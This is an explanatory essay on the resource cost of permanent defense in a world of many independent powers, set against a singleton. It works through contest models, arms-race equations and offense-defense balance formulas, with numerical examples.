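# The cost of permanent defense in a world of many independent powers

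## Why a peaceful world would still pay for defense

Suppose two powers live side by side and never fight. Each has defenses so good that the other could not conquer it, and both know this. To keep it that way, each spends a tenth of its output every year on shields, sensors and weapons for retaliation. Neither would spend this if it lived alone.

The figure of a tenth is invented, and the true one might be a hundredth or a half. How large it could be, and whether another political order would use fewer resources, are questions in the theory of the long-term future. This field uses economics, international relations and physics to study what civilization might look like over millions or billions of years.

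Each power's spending makes sense given the other's. A power that disarmed alone would be at the other's mercy. If both disarmed, and each could be certain of the other, both would be as safe as before and could put the tenth to better use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) describes arms races in much the same way. Every party would prefer that all arsenals were smaller, but each builds a large one to counter the others. Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest, meaning that what each side gets depends on what all sides spend.

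### Four terms

The alternative to a world of several powers is a world with one, which is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

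This is much broader than "world government". A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, as long as it coordinates action across the whole society. There can be any amount of variety below the top level. A federal state is similar on a smaller scale. Its provinces have their own laws and quarrels, but none of them keeps an army against the others.

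Distance also matters, because a power doesn't need to pay for defense against rivals that can never reach it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

A pluralistic world, which some writers call "multipolar", has several independent powers and no authority above them. Today's world of sovereign states is pluralistic, and so is the pair of armed neighbors described above.

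Defense dominance is the condition in which protecting something requires far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it. Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours gives an extreme example in a 2026 talk on war between galaxies, which relays an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. An attacker in a neighboring galaxy uses an enormous amount of energy to launch an object at close to the speed of light. Wiblin explains that the defender can push the object slightly off course with lasers instead of destroying it, and because space is so empty, it then misses everything.

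Defense dominance is a ratio between the costs of attack and defense, so it doesn't determine how much the defender must spend. If an attack costs a thousand units and the defense against it costs ten, the defender still has to spend the ten. Not everyone accepts that defense would dominate, either. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that war in space would favor the defender, and that their confidence surprises him.

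Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilization has developed nearly all the useful technology that physics allows. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes a related conjecture by Bostrom that all the capabilities physics permits will eventually arrive if scientific and technological effort does not cease. That condition matters because a civilization could stagnate or collapse first.

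Technological maturity matters here for two reasons. Before it, a power has to worry that a rival will invent something that upsets the balance, so part of its security spending goes to research and hedges against surprise. After it, no power can out-invent another, and no further discovery will remove whatever security spending remains. The mature stage could also last a very long time. Spending a tenth of output on defense for as long as the stars burn would use far more in total than spending a tenth for the length of a cold war.

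### The problems a singleton could solve

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. He lists four that a world with many independent agencies at the top might never solve.

- Arms races could bring enormous destruction or even extinction. To this he adds one short sentence: "Arms races are costly even when they do not emanate in war."
- A race to colonize space could burn up the cosmic commons, the matter and energy that nobody has yet claimed. Here he relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts this result in the absence of a singleton.
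- A single state, elite or individual could gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to harm everyone else or to seize vast resources.
- Evolution among competing agents could run toward outcomes that almost nobody would want, and only a singleton could change the conditions that decide which agents flourish.

The seven-page note argues for none of these at length and contains no estimate of what an arms race without a war would cost.

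Some dangers on the list shrink once defense dominates and technology is mature. A decisive lead is mostly no longer a concern, because no one can pull far ahead by inventing something new when every power has nearly all useful technology, though it remains a serious danger until then. Arms races lose all or most of their power to end civilization, which leaves the problem of their cost, mentioned by Bostrom in one sentence. The colonization race and the evolutionary problem remain largely unchanged, since neither requires conquest.

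### Three kinds of cost

What remains sorts into standing defense, races for unclaimed resources, and the loss of other aims when rivalry rewards only power.

Standing defense is what a power permanently spends so that others leave it alone. According to Wiblin, a prudent civilization that filled a galaxy would need sensor networks light-years across, clouds of dust along the likely lines of attack, a hidden force that could retaliate after a first strike, and a constant watch for infiltration by self-replicating enemy probes.

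Some of the resources used for defense would never appear in a defense budget. Anything on a fixed or predictable path is an easy target for a distant laser, so Wiblin's careful civilization takes its stars apart and spreads their hydrogen among billions of habitats on shifting, random orbits. He notes that this is somewhat less energy-efficient than leaving the stars in place and building collectors around them. The lost energy is part of what the civilization gives up for defense.

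*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes the social losses from a general struggle over resources, which include spending on protection, security services and armaments, casualties, and missed opportunities to collaborate. Without fighting there would be no casualties, but mistrust could still cause all the other losses.

Powers also spend resources racing to claim unowned territory, but unlike spending on standing defense, this ends when nothing is left to claim. Wiblin expects a land grab lasting a few million years, after which whoever settled a galaxy probably keeps it. If first possession is close to permanent, powers may be willing to burn a lot of fuel to arrive a few years earlier. Carlsmith describes a race in which each party wastes resources to go as fast as possible, although all of them would rather go slower. The race happens only once, but the fuel burned in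 it is lost permanently. So the same defender's advantage that reduces the resources needed for standing defense may increase the waste in the race.

The loss of other aims is the least familiar of the three. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom imagines "eudaemonic" agents, who care about things such as friendship, art and play, living alongside agents who put everything into growth. Even if all existing property rights were respected, the growth-focused agents could take most of the unowned space, leaving the others with a dwindling share of the whole. Bostrom considers that a disaster in its own right, because the growth-focused agents would use up resources that could have served better purposes.

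Powers might also change their conduct before anyone overtakes them. A power that expects to fall behind has a reason to cut back on whatever does not add to its strength, and Bostrom thinks such anticipation could bring the effects on early. In that case, fear of a growth-obsessed rival would cause the loss without any conquest, and perhaps without such a rival existing.

This loss should be kept apart from the other two mainly because it may need a different remedy. Carlsmith argues that in an arms race or a colonization race, all the parties do worse than they could, so they all have a motive to agree on something better. He is optimistic that better technology for making credible commitments will help them do it. But power-maximizing agents, he argues, have no such motive, because they value growth and control for their own sake and would gain nothing from a treaty to slow down. The losses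 can also increase one another. An agent that likes building weapons forces every neighbor within range to keep spending more on defense, and no promise of mutual restraint will tempt it to stop.

### A different question from survival

The best-known arguments about pluralistic worlds concern whether many independent powers, armed with ever more dangerous technology, would eventually wipe each other out. The costs described above arise even if they never do. The two powers in the opening example have survived and will continue to survive, but they still spend resources on defense.

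In his 2004 essay, Bostrom likewise supposes that no sudden cataclysm ends life and that evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organization. He still classes the outcome as an existential risk, a term that covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction, because everything of value could gradually disappear. In a much milder case, a world could lose a twentieth of its resources to mutual suspicion and be splendid in every other way.

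A catastrophe may never happen, but standing defense uses up resources continuously. To someone who values resources in strict proportion to their amount, permanently losing a tenth of everything is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it, a risk few people would dismiss. Someone who thinks the first billion settled stars matter far more than the last billion should worry much more about catastrophe than about waste, and may reasonably consider the resources used for defense a secondary concern.

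Wiblin concludes that defense and war will probably waste little of the universe's resources, because mature civilizations are so hard to dislodge. An attacker would use up far more resources in the war than it could gain. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by attacking others.

Wiblin's argument against war is strong, but it does less to show that peace is cheap. In his account, the defender has the advantage as long as it prepares ahead of time, and those preparations have to be paid for. He says they are affordable at such a scale but doesn't say what fraction of resources they would take. He also assumes the two sides are 2.5 million light-years apart, and he says the defender's advantage grows with distance. Two powers in the same planetary system, where light crosses from one to the other in minutes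 or hours, would have far less warning and might need to spend a good deal more. How much more is an open question. Wiblin calls the literature on weapons of this sort tiny, and a single analysis should not settle it.

### How to count the loss

A common measure makes these different losses comparable. Let R be the resources the powers would have for their own purposes in a world where nobody had to guard against anybody. Let U be what they actually have left for those purposes. The cost is then

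L = 1 − U/R,

the share of available resources that rivalry uses up. For the two armed neighbors, U is nine-tenths of R and L is 10%.

When there are several kinds of loss, the fractions that remain after each are multiplied together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a race for unclaimed space destroys 30% of the resources there, and the winners then use a tenth of the remainder for standing defense. They keep 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the original resources, so L is 37%. The race accounts for 30 percentage points of that loss and standing defense for only 7, so the race does more than four times the damage, although it may be very brief by cosmic standards.

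The cost of permanent defense is only what a world of many independent powers spends beyond what a peaceful world would spend. Wiblin points out that the lasers that deflect an enemy's projectiles are the sort that a careful owner of large structures in space would build anyway, to turn aside stray debris. Both worlds would spend this money, so it doesn't count toward the cost. Civilian benefits from security spending also reduce the loss.

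The comparison world, where nobody needs to guard against anybody, is an ideal, not a singleton. A singleton has no outside rivals within reach, but by Bostrom's definition it must be able to put down internal threats, which takes some kind of policing. He adds that certain types would have substantial extra bureaucratic costs. L is therefore the most a singleton could save by ending these rivalries, before subtracting the cost of running it. Bostrom leaves open which amount is larger, saying it depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how severe the coordination problems are.

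The measure U is weakest for the loss of other aims, because a resource is lost only relative to somebody's purposes. A power that gives up art and leisure purely to keep pace with a rival has clearly lost something it values. But a power-maximizing agent that turns an unclaimed galaxy into more spaceships has lost nothing, and U looks good if that agent's purposes count equally with everyone else's. Counting the galaxy as a loss requires a judgment about which purposes matter, which Bostrom makes openly. Standing defense and races among powers that would all rather slow down require no such judgment, since every party would be glad to have the resources back.

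## How arming against rivals uses up resources

The example of two armed neighbors each spending a tenth of output on defense used an invented figure. Economists derive such figures from the rivals' incentives, using simple mathematical models of a contest. The models are crude, and their estimates of the cost range from almost nothing to almost all of output, depending on the inputs. They are more useful for finding out which features of a rivalry raise or lower the cost.

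### A contest for a fixed prize

The standard model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, say a moon rich in useful metals. Rival i spends xᵢ on the rivalry and cannot get it back, whatever happens. Its share of the prize is

pᵢ = xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ).

The share can be either part of the moon or a chance of getting all of it, which are worth the same to a rival that doesn't mind risk. The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in spending turns into a lead in the outcome. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it gets about 59% of the prize when m is 0.5, two-thirds when m is 1 and four-fifths when m is 2.

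Each rival chooses the spending that makes pᵢV − xᵢ as large as possible, taking what the others spend as given. It keeps adding units until the last one brings in exactly one unit's worth of extra prize. With this share formula, the gain from one more unit is m × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) × V/xᵢ. Identical rivals each end up with a share of 1/n, so the condition becomes

m × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) × V/x = 1.

Each rival therefore spends m(n − 1)V/n², and all of them together spend

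m(n − 1)V/n.

Dissipation, the share of the prize that the rivalry uses up, is m(n − 1)/n. When m is 1, two rivals together spend half the prize, and ten rivals spend nine-tenths of it. Each of the ten spends 9% of the prize to get 10% of it, for a net gain of 1% of the prize. If all ten spent a hundredth as much, each would still get a tenth of the prize and keep nearly all of its value. But if only nine did so, the other one could take most of the prize by spending slightly more than those nine combined.

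The formula works only when the decisiveness m is no greater than n/(n − 1), because a rival that expects to spend more than it gains can choose to spend nothing. The limit is 2 for two rivals, who at that point spend the entire prize between them, and 10/9 for ten rivals. Above the limit, identical rivals cannot all settle on the same fixed level of spending, because somebody would always do better to quit or to outspend the rest. The formula also assumes that everyone can afford the spending, that nobody sees the others' choices first, and that the prize stays the same size however much anyone spends.

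The share of its resources that a whole civilization loses to arming depends on how large the prize is compared with everything else. If the moon is worth a tenth of the two rivals' combined resources and m is 1, they lose a twentieth of those resources.

### When all output is up for grabs

The assumption of a fixed prize fits an unclaimed moon better than an economy, because arming takes workers and materials away from producing the goods in dispute. Economists call this the trade-off between guns and butter, and Jack Hirshleifer was the first in recent decades to put it at the center of a theory of conflict. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) sets out a simple version with two countries, which extends easily to any number of countries.

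Each side divides its resources R between arms, G, and production, R − G. No side has a secure claim to what it produces, so all output goes into a common pot, which the sides divide by the same share formula as before, with arms in place of xᵢ.

With n identical sides, the pot is n(R − G). One more unit of arms raises a side's share by m(n − 1)/(n²G), so its gain is m(n − 1)(R − G)/(nG). The price of that unit is one unit of output it no longer produces. But it would have kept only 1/n of that output, so its own loss is just 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives G = m(n − 1)(R − G), and so the share of resources that goes to arms is

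G/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

Because the sides consume only what is in the pot, this share is also L, the loss to rivalry.

| Decisiveness m | Rivals | Fixed prize: share of the prize spent | All output contested: share of resources spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45% | 82% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
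| 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | formula fails | 95% |

The two models agree when m is 1 and differ a great deal when m is small. Ten rivals with a decisiveness of 0.1 spend 9% of a fixed prize on arms, but almost half of their resources if all output is contested. In the contest for a moon, each rival bears the full loss of every unit it puts into arms. When all output goes into one pot, a side that moves a unit from production to arms shrinks the pot for everybody, and nine-tenths of the loss falls on others, so each side arms heavily.

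This model also has no upper limit on m. A side with no arms would get nothing from the pot, so no side gains by disarming completely.

### Decisiveness and the breakdown of anarchy

Decisiveness depends on military technology. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War were more decisive than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. In his model, greater decisiveness always leads to more guns and less consumption.

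High decisiveness can also end the rivalry. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He considers it a spontaneous order, distinct from chaos, but a fragile one. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to remain viable. Otherwise it may give way to a formless condition he calls "amorphy", or to something more organized, such as a hierarchy.

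A small example illustrates the condition on decisiveness, m. Suppose two sides put equal fractions of their territory's resources into arms in every round of rivalry. One side has four times as much territory, so it has four times as many arms, and the next round divides the territory in the ratio 4ᵐ to 1. If m is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 2 to 1, then to about 1.4 to 1, and the sides drift toward equality. If m is 2, the lead grows to 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, and soon only one power remains. The dividing line in this example is an m of 1.

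The condition on income follows from the guns-or-butter formula, which leaves each side R/(1 + m(n − 1)) to live on. If R is 100 and m is 0.5, each side has 20 when there are nine rivals and about 18 when there are ten. If a side needs 20 to survive, ten rivals cannot all survive.

Hirshleifer's conditions help narrow down the cost of a lasting pluralistic world. Where decisiveness (m) is high and nothing else protects the weak, independent powers would probably not stay independent for long. So if several powers persist, m is likely to be fairly low, unless the defender's advantage keeps them independent. With two powers and an m below 1, the guns-or-butter formula gives a loss of less than half of their resources. With many powers the loss can be much higher, since ten rivals with an m of 0.9 spend 89% of their resources on arms.

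### Richardson's arms race

The contest formulas describe where spending settles, but they don't describe how it gets there. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, tackled that problem in the first half of the twentieth century. Let x and y be the arms of two countries. Richardson's equations for how fast each changes are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure fatigue, each country's tendency to cut back because arms are expensive. g and h represent grievances or ambitions, which make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbor.

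The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, which means that the two countries' fatigue outweighs their reactions to each other. For identical countries, this condition is a > k, and each ends up with arms of g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 10, a country that did not react to its neighbor would hold 10 units of arms. If k is 0.5, both hold 20, and if k is 0.9, both hold 100, so a stable arms race can still be very expensive. If k is greater than a and the countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

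Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. They include no prize, budget or choice, and they take the reaction numbers as given, so they can't show whether a country gains anything by reacting as it does. In the model, neither country can attack, bargain or look ahead.

Rivals react differently once the model gives them a motive for arming. In a Tullock contest between two rivals for a prize worth V, with m equal to 1, a rival whose opponent spends y does best to spend √(Vy) − y. This amount rises with y until y reaches a quarter of V, then falls, and a rival spends nothing if its opponent spends V or more. In Richardson's equations, more arms on one side always lead the other side to arm more.

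### Rivalries with no end date

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), the political scientist Robert Powell models two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. The model has no final period. Powell found conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in which neither state attacks. Among the peaceful outcomes, one is best for both states. They can reach it with strategies that depend only on the present situation, so they don't need to remember and punish past misconduct, as agreements often require.

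Powell concluded more broadly that the notion of anarchy has little significance specific to international politics. If he is right, putting everyone under one government may not end the problem, since groups inside a state can also arm to gain control of it.

In a simple model of two armed rivals, peace lasts only if each state prefers it to war, and spending on arms weakens that preference. Suppose two equal states have 100 units of resources a year each. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of their combined resources, and the winner would hold the remaining 160 with no rival left to guard against. An even chance of winning is worth 80 a year, while peace is worth 100 minus what each state spends on arms. Once each spends more than 20 a year, both would rather gamble on war.

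The political scientist James Fearon models this kind of feedback in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). A state that arms to deter its neighbor benefits less from the status quo, which makes it more dangerous to the neighbor and gives the neighbor reason to arm more in turn. In the usual account, known as the security dilemma, peaceful states waste resources on arms because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. In Fearon's model the waste arises without that uncertainty, so two powers that understood each other perfectly might still arm wastefully.

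Skaperdas gives an example of how a long future can make war more attractive. In each of two periods there are 100 units of butter, and each side has to spend 20 on guns. If they settle, each gets half the butter and keeps 30 after arming. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units, and each side can expect only 20 on average after arming. But the war also eliminates the loser, so the winner gets all 100 units in the next period and needs no guns. Before the war, each side can therefore expect 50 on average in the next period, compared with 30 if they settle again. War is the better choice if the next period counts more than half as much as the present one.

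In Skaperdas's model, two sides fight to end the cost of arming. Where no power can conquer another, that reason to fight disappears, but so does the only way to end the cost without relying on trust. Any spending on arms that they need is then permanent.

Powers might also spend resources on arms for reasons other than survival. In Fearon's model, states use arms to deter attack, to take territory, and to influence how disputed issues are resolved. Two powers in neighboring star systems might be unable to invade each other but still quarrel over shipping lanes or mining rights, with the better-armed side getting better terms. Fearon finds that states can cooperate on such issues by limiting their military competition, but only within a "war constraint", meaning that neither would rather attack. If conquest is hopeless, the constraint should leave plenty of room for such limits, though states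 may still not adopt them.

In a published correction, Fearon adds that when one state starts to value territory more, the other tends to arm more, provided that the two compete over issues and choose their arms at the same time. A neighbor that is very eager to expand therefore tends to raise a state's military costs even if it never attacks.

### When a long contest uses up the whole prize

Many rivalries consist of a series of encounters. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of the prize used up in competition depends less on the length of the series than on whether an early lead lasts.

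In one model, two players fight a series of battles for a single final prize. Each player chooses how much effort to spend in each battle, and a rule determines the overall winner from the record of victories. If the rule allows a player to win after a finite number of battles, total effort is always less than the value of the prize.

In many contests, total spending stays well below the value of the prize because the player who falls behind is discouraged and spends less. Take a best-of-three contest in which each battle follows the Tullock formula with m equal to 1, so that a player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the spending on it. If the players are level going into the third battle, together they spend half the value of the prize on it. If one player has won the first battle, together they spend only about 19% on the second, and the leader wins it three times out of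 four. Over the whole contest, they can expect to spend about 64% of the prize between them, compared with 50% in a single battle.

In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead of the other, and the contest may last forever. Deng and colleagues prove that the players' spending still stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large the required lead. Only the total number of wins on each side matters, so an early win keeps its value indefinitely. Once a player is far enough ahead, the other practically gives up.

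A small change in the rules removes this effect. If the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's progress. As K increases, the players' total effort approaches the full value of the prize. The same happens in a tug-of-war that may return to the start at random after each battle, if the lead required to win is large.

Deng and colleagues also describe a contest in which outside shocks repeatedly give a challenger the chance to unseat the incumbent. The incumbent has a strong advantage each time, but over enough rounds it will almost certainly lose its place. Here, too, the players use up nearly the whole prize. The general condition for this is that both players will almost certainly be in a weak position at some stage, so no lead is safe until the contest ends.

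Deng and colleagues compare their shocks to technological upheavals, such as the arrival of the smartphone, which ended Nokia's lead in mobile phones. While new inventions can still overturn a military lead, rivals have reason to keep spending at a high rate. Once a civilization reaches technological maturity, such upheavals should be rarer, and a power that is behind may accept its position. The comparison is loose because their proofs cover only two players and, in the Tullock case, require m to be no greater than 1 in each battle. They conjecture that the main ideas extend to more players.

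Their model also has an extreme case that seems to fit a world without conquest. If no series of battles could ever produce a winner, neither player would make any effort, but each would get half the prize anyway. An armed peace is different, because there is new output to contest every year, and a power that stopped arming might lose its share. If the rivals contest each year's output separately and their arms wear out within the year, the guns-or-butter formula applies every year, and the loss is the same fraction of resources over a million years as over one.

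### Unequal rivals and bargains

The formulas so far are for identical rivals. In a contest for a fixed prize, inequality between rivals lowers total spending. If two rivals both value a prize at 100 and m is 1, they spend 50 in total. If one values it at only 25, the total falls to 20, because the less interested rival spends little and the other doesn't need to spend much more.

In the guns-or-butter model, inequality changes how the loss from arming is divided, but not its total. Skaperdas shows that the less productive country arms more, because it gives up less butter for each unit of resources it puts into guns. Suppose two countries have one unit of resources each, m is 1, and the first country is four times as productive. Without arms, they would make 4 and 1 units of butter. In equilibrium, the productive country builds half as many guns as its rival and ends up with a third of the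 butter. Total output is 2.5, half of the potential 5, and two equal countries would lose the same share. As long as every side still produces some butter, the loss is m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)) of potential output, however unequal the sides are.

The less productive country in this example consumes about 1.67 units, more than the 1 it could make in a world without arms, so it would refuse a treaty under which both sides disarmed and kept their own output. A treaty could still leave both better off, but the productive country would have to compensate the other. Skaperdas connects the result to the tribal federations of Central Asia, which repeatedly subjugated richer and more settled states. He warns against reading it too literally, since productive countries are sometimes also the powerful ones, and the less productive side may not come out ahead if the model allows a more complex relation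 between resources and butter.

The assumption that all output is contested is extreme, and relaxing it quickly lowers the share of resources that goes to arms. If half of each country's output were beyond its rival's reach, two equal countries with an m of 1 would put a quarter of their resources into arms instead of half.

Rivals also have good reasons to settle, because war is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. Skaperdas shows that whether an expected settlement reduces arming depends on how the rivals expect to divide what is in dispute. Suppose two sides contest a resource worth 100, m is 1, and a war would destroy four-fifths of it. If they expected to fight, each would spend only 5 on arms, because so little would be left for the winner. If they instead expect to divide the whole 100 in proportion to their chances of winning a war, each spends 25 to improve its bargaining position.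 Both still do better by settling, since each ends up with 25 after paying for its arms, compared with an expected 5 from war.

Now suppose that the two sides avoid war, and each receives what it could expect from fighting plus half of the 80 units that a war would have destroyed. Arms then affect only the division of the 20 units that would have survived. Each side spends 5, and total spending falls from 50 to 10. Skaperdas says that all the standard symmetric bargaining solutions lead to this division in the simple model. In more general models the solutions differ, and those that give less weight to what each side could get by fighting lead to less arming.

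On this view, international law and customs that discourage threats can save resources without greatly changing any state's relative position. Skaperdas adds that this depends on states widely recognizing such laws and customs as a way to settle disputes, and that force might still decide the outcome if everything else failed.

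## How a defender's advantage changes what is spent

In the guns-or-butter model, an additional gun is equally useful for taking a neighbor's butter and for keeping one's own. Many real weapons are more useful for one than the other. A fort can hold a mountain pass for years but can't be used to attack a capital. Where defense has a large advantage, powers might need fewer arms of every kind, or they might spend as much as before but buy forts instead of guns.

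### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. Householders can bar their windows without alarming their neighbors, but Jervis argued that states seldom have such an option. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other countries therefore had reason to worry whatever the British intended.

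Jervis argues that the security dilemma weakens when defense has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He measures this advantage by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack.

Suppose a state can offset each dollar its neighbor spends on arms by spending fifty cents on defense. If one state adds $100 of arms, its neighbor restores its own safety with $50. Even if the first state treats that $50 as a new threat, it needs to spend only $25 in reply, and the total spent by both levels off at $200. If each reply instead takes $1.20 for every dollar, the replies run to $120, $144 and $173, and keep growing until one state runs out of money.

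Jervis thinks that when defense is much stronger than attack, each state can keep forces far smaller than its rival's and ignore much of what the rival builds. He saw a similar effect in nuclear deterrence, where neither side can protect itself from attack but each can destroy the other in return. When he wrote, the United States spent less than one percent of its gross national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. Most of that paid for redundant systems, as insurance against the worst case.

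This explains why an arms race should stop, but it is less helpful for predicting how much the rivals spend afterwards. The economist Herschel Grossman asks why borders are usually fortified even after states settle a territorial dispute peacefully. He assumes that states can settle only if their promises not to attack are credible, so he studies the advantage of attacking first and how quickly fortifications decay or become obsolete.

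Two small models help show whether a strong defense saves money or only redirects it. Both apply the standard contest formula to invented inputs, so they are illustrations rather than established results.

### Output that rivals cannot reach

Go back to the guns-or-butter model, but let rivals seize only a share t of each side's output. The remaining 1 − t stays with whoever produced it. One more unit of arms now wins only t times as much as before, so its gain is t × m(n − 1)(R − G)/(nG). It also costs its owner more. The side gives up one unit of output, of which it would have kept 1 − t outright and a further t/n from the common pot. Setting the gain equal to this loss gives the share of resources that goes to arms:

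G/R = t·m(n − 1) / (t·m(n − 1) + n(1 − t) + t).

When t is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one. When the decisiveness m is 1, it simplifies to t(n − 1)/n. Two powers that can reach only a tenth of each other's output therefore spend 5% of their resources on arms, compared with 50% when all of it is exposed. Ten such powers spend 9%, compared with 90%.

Low decisiveness makes the saving larger still. For ten rivals with an m of 0.1, the share that goes to arms falls from 47% to about 8% if half of all output is out of reach, and to 1% if nine-tenths is. Once most of its output is safe, a side can no longer pass most of the cost of its guns on to the others. (The formula is reliable only for an m of up to 1. Above that, a side may do better to disarm and live on what nobody can take.)

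These results support Jervis, but the model treats the defender's protection as free, as if mountains or distance supplied it. A power that has to build its own defenses would also have to count their cost.

### Shields that somebody has to buy

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as a ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. In the second model, that ratio is a number k. A defender holds something worth V and spends d on shields. An attacker sees the shields, spends a, and takes the prize with probability

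a/(a + kd).

If k is 10, the attacker must spend ten times as much as the defender for an even chance.

The first unit of attack brings an expected gain of V/(kd). If kd is at least V, that unit is worth no more than it costs and later units are worth even less, so the attacker does not attack. The deterrence cost, the least a defender must spend to make an attack unprofitable, is therefore V/k.

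A defender might prefer to spend less than deterrence costs and accept some risk. The attacker then does best to spend √(kdV) − kd, and the defender keeps its property with probability √(kd/V). After paying d for shields, the defender can expect √(kdV) − d, which is largest when d is kV/4. That spending equals the deterrence cost, V/k, when k is 2. So for k below 2 the defender spends kV/4 and accepts some risk of loss, and for k above 2 it spends V/k and faces no attack.

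| Defender's advantage k | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% of V | 19% of V | 75% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

As k rises from 0.5 to 2 in the top rows of the table, the defender spends four times as much because shields have become worth buying. Total spending by both sides also rises, from 31% of the prize to 50%. Beyond k = 2, every tenfold improvement in defense cuts total spending by nine-tenths. The two sides therefore spend the most when the defender has a modest advantage, and they spend little only when that advantage is overwhelming.

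The exact cutoff comes from setting decisiveness at 1. If it were 0.5, a tiny attack would return a lot for its size, so some raiding would always pay. With k at 100 and shields worth 1% of V, the attacker would spend 0.25% of V for about a 0.5% chance of winning. Such raids would be a nuisance, but a fixed cost for launching any attack could stop them.

The fraction of its wealth a defender must spend, 1/k, doesn't depend on how rich it is. A power that grows a million times wealthier has a million times more to steal, so if k stays the same, it has to spend the same fraction on defense.

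Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, also distinguish fortifications from offensive weapons, using a model of a whole economy. They concentrate on the possibility that nobody builds offensive weapons and all property is fully secure. The lower rows of the table describe a similar world, where property can be perfectly safe while its owners keep paying for fortifications.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who makes independent attempts to break into a system and a defender who invests to make each attempt less likely to succeed. In one worked example, a break-in would gain the attacker 10 and cost the defender 10, each attempt costs 1, and an attempt on the unprotected system has a 75% chance of success. By the paper's formulas, the attacker puts in an effort of about 1.9 if the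 defender spends nothing. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first tries harder, reaching an effort of 3.7 when the defender has spent about 2.2. The attacker's effort then falls, and it stops attacking when the defender's spending reaches 6.9, which Ebel and Mitra call the "Price of Deterrence".

In that example deterrence uses up 69% of what it protects, and it is still the defender's cheapest choice. Its cost depends heavily on what the attacker hopes to gain. If a break-in brought the attacker only 2, the same formulas would put the cost of deterrence at 0.9. Ebel and Mitra conjecture that this rise and fall resembles the Soviet Union's position in the Cold War.

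In both models of attack, attackers make the most effort against a half-built defense. A power that starts to protect itself and then runs out of money may therefore draw more of that effort than one that never started.

### Two patient powers

The prize in these contests is a fixed sum, but a patient power would value a lasting conquest far more, as in Skaperdas's two-period example, so deterrence could become very expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) addresses this by extending Fearon's model of arming and deterrence. Keeping the peace takes few arms when defense has a very large advantage. The arms needed increase as the advantage shrinks, until no amount will deter an attack.

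Numbers put into their formulas show how steep the rise is. Take two equal states that value the future as much as the present. Suppose that a war costs nothing beyond the arms and that the winner gains the loser's whole output for good. Leave smaller disputes aside. An attacker then throws a full year's resources into one blow, and a state that spends a share g of its resources on arms is safe only if

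1 − g ≥ 2/(1 + kg).

The left side is what a state keeps each year at peace. The right side is an attacker's chance of winning multiplied by the doubled income it would then have. Each state must spend a third of its resources on arms when k is 6, about 13% when k is 10, 1% when it is 100 and 0.1% when it is 1,000. If k is below about 5.8, peace fails however much they spend.

When k is large, the results are close to V/k, so even perfect patience does not make deterrence ruinous if defense is strong enough. The attacker is limited by what it can put into a single year's attack.

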